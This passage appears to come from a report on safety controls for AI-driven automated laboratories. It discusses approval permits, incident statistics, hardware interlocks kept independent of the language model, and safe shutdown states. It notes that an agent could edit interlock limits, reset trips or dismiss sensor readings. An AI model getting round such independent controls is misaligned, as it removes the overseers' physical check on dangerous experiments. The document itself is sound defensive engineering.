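A laboratory can reduce the number of approval requests by approving a range of actions instead of each one. In the trapped-ion system, a person can issue a permit for a set number of uses and revoke it at any time. *Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more independence after it has operated without incident, typically for hundreds of operations. Hundreds may be too few, because a system with no incidents in 300 operations could still have a true incident rate of about 1%. At that rate, the 11,382 instrument operations in AutoDNA's longest demonstration would produce more than 100 incidents. The required number of incident-free operations should depend on how many operations will follow and how much damage one incident could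 do.

### Interlocks that do not depend on the model

A simple interlock for a reactor is a separate temperature switch that cuts power to the heater at 90 °C. It works the same way regardless of which program gave the command or why, as did the interlock that cut the beam of the Swiss proton accelerator.

One reason to keep the language model out of emergency stops is that it may respond too slowly. The dye-mixing agent took an average of 19 seconds to propose a mixture. A reaction warming by 1 °C per second would gain 19 °C in that time. A network failure can also make the model unreachable, and ordinary software may have to wait for other tasks to finish. In MBF Bioscience's design, an emergency stop goes directly to the hardware instead of joining the queue of pending commands.

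The other reason is that safeguards protect much better when their failures have different causes. Suppose a software check misses one dangerous command in 100 and an interlock fails to respond one time in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both safeguards will fail on about one dangerous command in 100,000. But if they share a thermometer and it sticks at 70 °C, both will fail at once, and the calculation no longer applies. The interlock therefore needs its own sensor and its own connection to the power supply. For the same reason, an agent should not be able to edit the interlock's limits, reset it after it trips or dismiss its readings.

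*Safe-SDL* partly achieves this separation by placing its barrier functions on dedicated hardware, with verified software that rejects unsafe commands from the levels above. The barrier function adjusts the heating smoothly and lets the experiment continue. An interlock usually ends the experiment, so its limit should be somewhat above the controller's, but far enough below the point of damage to give the equipment time to respond.

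Switching everything off is not always safe. If the interlock stopped a reactor's stirrer and cooling pump along with its heater, heat could build up in parts of the mixture. The reaction itself also produces heat, which turning off the heater does not remove, so the vessel may also need emergency cooling and a pressure relief valve. A complete shutdown of the ion trap would lose the ions. Engineers have to choose a safe state for each instrument and test that the interlock reaches it, using harmless material and with the language model disconnected.
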